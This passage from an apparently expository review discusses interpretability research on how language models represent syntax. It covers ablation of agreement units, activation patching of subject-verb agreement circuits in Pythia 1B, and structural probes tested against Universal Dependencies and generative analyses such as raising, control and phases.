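To check that the units matter, Kryvosheieva and colleagues disabled them and tested the model on the other half of the same BLiMP set. Average accuracy across all phenomena fell by these amounts:

| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of units set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 1% of units set to their average | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |
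| 5% of units set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

Only the first row shows a large difference. Setting units to their average value should do less incidental damage than setting them to zero, but with this method, changing random units had almost as much effect as changing the selected ones. The effect also varied widely between models. Setting the selected 1% to zero lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.76.

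The overlap in units between types of agreement is still only a correlation. One could remove the units selected for determiner-noun agreement, then test whether accuracy on subject-verb agreement falls more than accuracy on other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the role of the shared units still needs this kind of causal test.

### Agreement in other languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also selected units for subject-verb agreement in 90 languages, using the multilingual Gemma model. The overlap between two languages' units ranged from none, for example between Tamil and Breton, to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. For 57 of the languages, they had complete descriptions of grammatical features such as word order. Across 1,586 pairs of these languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units.

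Serbo-Croatian and Czech are closely related and share many words and endings, so some units might respond to those rather than to grammar. Comparing language pairs with similar grammar but few shared words would help separate the two explanations.

Evidence from within a single language avoids part of this problem. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in five model families and 29 languages, changing the subject, for example, from "I" to "she". The models used more similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject than for languages whose verbs don't. English was in between, but it resembled the first group more when the verb needed its third-person ending, as in "she speaks". English's relationship to the other languages is the same with or without that ending, so it can't explain the shift.

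Gidi and colleagues used prompts that name a verb and ask for its conjugation after a given pronoun. This makes languages easy to compare, but the subject is always next to the verb form. The shared heads may help with conjugation even if they cannot identify the subject of an ordinary sentence.

### From the subject to the verb

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B, the model in which Kumon and Yanaka found the three filler-gap heads. They gave it sentence openings like "The keys to the cabinet" and measured the log ratio of the probabilities of the correct and incorrect verbs. Ten units in feed-forward blocks process the grammatical number of "keys", attention head 13.7 carries it to "cabinet", and eight more units there affect the choice of verb.

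The model's average preference for the correct verb was 3.48. Replacing the activations of these 19 components with their averages reduced it to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Patching in activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number reversed it to −2.29. Changing the subject itself gave −3.48, so the patch produced 83% of the full effect (a shift of 5.77 out of 6.96). The components also handled agreement across relative clauses and in natural sentences from Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues selected them partly by hand and do not consider them the complete mechanism, because another head also carries some information about number.

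The heads that Pythia 1B used to choose verbs changed during training, although its behaviour hardly did. By step 2,000, it already chose the correct verbs for 99% of the test pairs, with two heads in layer 15 carrying most of the information. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important. An explanation of one version of a model may therefore be wrong for a later version that gives the same answers.

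#### A link is not a parser

Unlike probes, these experiments can support a tree-based explanation with components that move information between linked words and change the prediction. But they cover only two kinds of link, whereas a parser would have to find a syntactic head for every word, including articles and adverbs that have no bearing on the next verb. The main attention heads for gaps and for agreement in Pythia 1B are also different, so there is no sign yet of a single component that handles both kinds of link. Kryvosheieva and colleagues likewise found no unit that was in the top 1% for all 67 BLiMP sets.

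Patching also doesn't show how a head picks the right word. In the agreement templates of Yao and colleagues, the subject is always the first noun, so head 13.7 might follow a simpler rule instead of parsing the sentence. The components they identified also failed on sentences with an added adverb, even though the adverb doesn't change the link between subject and verb.

The evidence from longer filler-gap sentences is mixed. Boguraev and colleagues took directions from single-clause sentences and tested them on sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The effect dropped at "said" and recovered by "liked". The drop alone is not evidence against a tree, because a model that reads from left to right can't link "who" to "liked" before reaching it. But transfer between short and long sentences was weak overall, whereas a parser would draw the same kind of link in both.

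A link in a parse tree is either present or absent, while the model's filler-gap mechanism varies in strength. People readily accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but not "I know what she hates art and loves", although both take the object out of the second of two joined verb phrases. Boguraev and Mahowald found that how strongly 25 models predicted a gap in such sentences correlated with human ratings, at 0.54 to 0.80. In three of these models, directions from ordinary embedded questions also had more effect where the model predicted a gap more strongly. These models seem to use their usual filler-gap mechanism but block it to an extent that depends on the words.

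Combining patching with a structural probe would test the connection to a tree more directly. One could patch heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 from a "who" sentence into a "that" sentence and apply the probe to the later layers. If the heads contribute to a parse, the probe's predicted distance between "that" and "liked" in the patched sentence should move towards its predicted distance between "who" and "liked" in the "who" sentence, while the distances among the other words stay the same.

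## Structure that the annotated trees leave out

A structural probe learns its distances from annotated sentences, so the annotation scheme determines which tree it is trained to recover. Linguists disagree about the right tree, and the usual schemes leave out structure that is essential in many theories. The activations might contain some of that structure even though no probe was trained to find it.

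### What Universal Dependencies records

Many probing studies use Universal Dependencies, which covered 104 languages by late 2020. De Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021) explain in *Universal Dependencies* that the scheme is designed to give similar sentences similar trees in every language, so content words are the heads in its trees. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", "room" depends on "chased" and "from" depends on "room". Finnish expresses "from" with a case ending, but the Finnish sentence's tree has the same links between content words.

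Such a tree shows who did what to whom, but not necessarily how words group within phrases. The basic tree also cannot represent silent elements, such as the understood subject of "eat" in "She wants to eat".

Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies makes the function words heads instead, so "from" depends on "chased" and "room" depends on "from". In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on both schemes in 13 languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the probes attached about 3% more of the words correctly under Universal Dependencies. The gap exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but Basque and Turkish didn't follow this general pattern. Full parsers learned the two schemes about equally well (89.9% and 89.6%), so the gap doesn't arise simply because the surface trees are harder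 to predict.

Still, the probes recovered much of both trees. In Russian, they attached 71% of words correctly under one scheme and 69% under the other. A good score therefore doesn't show that a network encodes only one analysis, and neither score measures structure that both schemes omit.

### Identical trees for "seemed" and "wanted"

"They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have the same dependency tree. Generative syntax, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, gives them different structures. In the "seemed" sentence, "they" starts out as the subject of "annoy" and moves to the front. In the "wanted" sentence, "they" is the subject of "wanted" from the start, and "annoy" has a separate, silent subject. Many theories also put an extra layer around the embedded clause after "wanted", which increases the distance between "they" and the words inside that clause.

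Training a probe on generative trees is difficult because silent elements have no activations and linguists disagree about the correct trees. In *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, Kennedy (2025) avoided both problems by training the probe on ordinary dependency trees and comparing its distances for sentences like these two. If the probe captured only the dependency tree, the distances should be the same.

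Kennedy built 33,120 sentences from six verbs like "seem" and six like "want", and tested eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. These are the average predicted distances, without the 12% of word pairs that the probe parsed incorrectly:

| Word pair | Distance in the dependency tree | After "seemed" | After "wanted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
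| they, him | 3 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The three distances that cross into the embedded clause are significantly longer after "wanted", as the theory predicts. The distance within the clause is the same. But the difference for "to" is significant in only two of the eight models. This is puzzling because the extra layer should separate "they" from "to" as much as from "annoy". Kennedy suspects that the activations encode structure differently for "to" because it has so little meaning.

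Meaning could also explain the main result. In one sentence the annoying appears to happen, and in the other people want it to happen. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, "they" has the same activation in both sentences because it comes before the verb, so the difference must come from the later words. Head-driven phrase structure grammar, a rival to Chomsky's theories, treats the contrast between these verbs as mainly semantic and doesn't need a larger clause after "want". Kennedy accepts that the cause may be the extra role that "want" gives its subject, but argues that syntax and meaning can't be fully separated. If so, the distances don't favour the generative tree over its rivals.

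### Three sizes of embedded clause

Kennedy also varied the size of the embedded clause, in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations* (2025), with questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

"What" is the object of the embedded verb in all three kinds of question, so the two words are one link apart in the dependency tree. In Kennedy's generative trees, they are about 11, 13 and 15 steps apart. The structural probe for BERT-large gave the longest distances for the third kind, where the embedded clause is finite (has tense). Kennedy acknowledges that BERT might simply distinguish clauses with tense from those without.

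The comparison between "see" and "expect" is therefore more important, because neither embedded clause has tense, but it is also less convincing. In Kennedy's fitted model, the distance is longer after "expect" only when more than about seven words separate "what" from the embedded verb. Kennedy also analysed only the 4,034 of 18,252 sentences in which the probe linked "what" to that verb.

#### Phases

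Chen and Chin used the same three kinds of question to test for phases in larger models. In Chomsky's later theory, a phase is a clause-sized unit of which only the outer edge is accessible once the unit is complete. A question word therefore has to stop at the edge of each phase on its way to the front of the sentence. A full clause, the kind that can begin with "that", is a phase. So is the smaller unit inside it that contains the verb and introduces its subject. In Chen and Chin's analysis, "what" crosses one phase boundary in the "see" question, two in the "expect" question and three in the "think" question.

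Chen and Chin generated 1,000 triples of such questions, ran them through 13 models with probes trained on Universal Dependencies, and measured the distance between the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb. The two words were closer together in the finite clause than in the "see" question, and further apart in the infinitival clause (the one with "to"). Both effects appeared in most layers of every model. They estimated the effects at about 5 to 20% of the baseline distance.

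Chen and Chin propose that words inside the same completed phase have more similar activations. In their account, a phase boundary between the subject and the verb makes their activations less similar in both clauses, but in the finite clause both words are also inside a full clause, which makes them more similar. A simple rule that more structure means more distance can't explain why the finite clause brings the words together.

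This is an addition to phase theory, which concerns what a grammar can do, not how similar activations are. The theory also doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so if the words had been further apart in the finite clause, one could have said that the boundary outweighed the shared clause.

The baseline is also disputed. Chen and Chin assume that "him eat" contains no phase. Kennedy's analysis includes the layer that would make it a phase, and *Verbal Complement Clauses* (Felser, 1999) proposes a layer for aspect (how an event unfolds over time). If "him eat" contains a phase, the "see" and "expect" questions have the same number of phases, and the theory no longer clearly predicts a difference between them.

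### A simpler explanation from the annotation scheme

The argument for phases requires the embedded subject and verb to be equally far apart in all three dependency trees. Chen and Chin checked this with the parser spaCy, which gave the same distance in all three trees for 98.8% of the triples. But spaCy uses a different dependency scheme from the one the probes learned, and the two schemes seem to differ on whether these distances are equal.

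In the guideline Universal Dependencies' *xcomp*, the example "We expect them to change their minds" has "them" as the object of "expect". "Them" is therefore two links from "change". GUCorpling, which publishes guidelines for an English treebank, treats the noun after "let" or "allow" in the same way, and Kennedy's dependency diagrams do so for "see". In "think he ate", by contrast, "he" is the subject of "ate", one link away. The table compares these distances with Chen and Chin's results, given as the range of the 13 models' medians:

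| Embedded clause | Links between subject and verb | Words in between | Change in probe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| see him eat | 2 | 0 | baseline |
| expect him to eat | 2 | 1 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| think he ate | 1 | 0 | −0.10 to −0.29 |

A probe that learned Universal Dependencies should therefore put the subject and verb closer together in the finite clause, even if it learned nothing about phases. The tree predicts no difference between the other two clauses, but the extra word "to" could account for it, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes have more trouble linking a subject to its verb when other words separate them.

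This explanation is also uncertain, because one link fewer should reduce the distance by about 1, far more than the observed change. The probes may follow the annotated tree only loosely in these questions, since even on ordinary text they recovered only 56 to 67% of the links in their best layers. An extra word also doesn't always increase the distance. In Kennedy's study of "seem" and "want", adding "the" before the object had no significant effect on the object's distance from the verb.

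A direct test would be to retrain the probes on trees that attach "him" to "eat" in all three questions. If the finite clause still brought the words closer together, the annotation scheme could not be the reason. Comparing "help him eat" with "help him to eat" would show how much "to" contributes.

#### The distance from "what"

Chen and Chin's other measurement fits the annotated tree less well. In all 13 models, "what" was further from the embedded subject in the finite clause than in the "see" question. Under the guidelines, it should be closer in the finite clause, two links away instead of three.

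A parsing error could reverse this prediction. If the probe attaches "what" to the main verb, the distance is two links in "What did she see him eat?" and three in "What did she think he ate?". Such errors are plausible, since Kennedy's probe failed to link "what" to the embedded verb in 78% of sentences. Chen and Chin could check this by looking at the full trees their probes predict.

### Keeping the verb or the words the same

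The three questions also have different main verbs, and their embedded clauses differ in tense and case ("he" or "him"). To rule out the main verb as the cause, Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The subject and verb were further apart in the infinitival clause in all 13 models, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39.

This control shows that the difference doesn't depend on using two different main verbs. It doesn't separate phases from tense, case, the word "to" or the number of links in the annotated tree, because these all still change together. The finite clause also no longer brought the words closer together in four of the 13 models, where the median distance was slightly longer than in the "see" baseline. Chen and Chin attribute this to "expect" being a less typical verb for introducing a finite clause.

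#### Swapping the main verb's activation

Their strongest test used activation patching. They replaced the activation for "expect" with the one for a verb like "think", left the words of the question unchanged and measured the probe distances in later layers. If the model then treats the embedded clause as finite, the distance between "what" and "him" should grow and the distance between "him" and "eat" should shrink. The reverse swap should have the opposite effects.

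All four predictions held in eight of the 13 models, with changes typically between 0.2 and 0.6. Swapping two verbs of the same kind, such as "think" and "believe", had smaller effects with no consistent direction. The eight successes are unlikely to be due to chance. If the reverse swap always produced the opposite changes but the directions were otherwise random, only about three models would match.

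In three of the other five models, the predictions held for only one direction of the swap. In the remaining two, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, the change in distance between "what" and the subject was the opposite of what was predicted for both directions. The five exceptions range from 1 to 27 billion weights, so size alone doesn't explain them, and Chen and Chin have no other explanation. They suspect that the effect in Qwen3 4B, one of the five, depends more on surface features such as length than on phases.

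The patch rules out explanations based only on the visible words, because "him to eat" stays the same. It doesn't fully rule out explanations based on tense or case. The activation for "think" probably carries the information that the verb is usually followed by a subject like "he" and a verb with tense. It may also carry the information that the next noun is not the object of "think". Later layers could then represent "him" as the subject of "eat", which would reduce the distance between the two words in the annotated tree from two links to one. Phase theory and Universal Dependencies therefore predict the same change for this pair of words.

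Some generative linguists have also analysed "him" as the object of "expect", which they call "raising to object". Even if the probes do detect a difference in grammatical structure, it could be this one. A better test would use the subjunctive, as in "What did she demand he eat?", where the embedded clause is a full clause with "he" as its subject but the verb has no tense ending. The effect should be smaller than with "think he ate" if tense brings the words together, and should remain if the shared clause does, although the annotated tree would also predict that it remains.

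Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on any of this structure. Their patch changed distances between activations, but they did not measure its effect on the predicted words. One could apply the same patch to "What did she expect the student" and check whether "ate" becomes a more likely continuation and "to" a less likely one. "The student" has the same form as a subject and as an object, so its case would not indicate the kind of clause.
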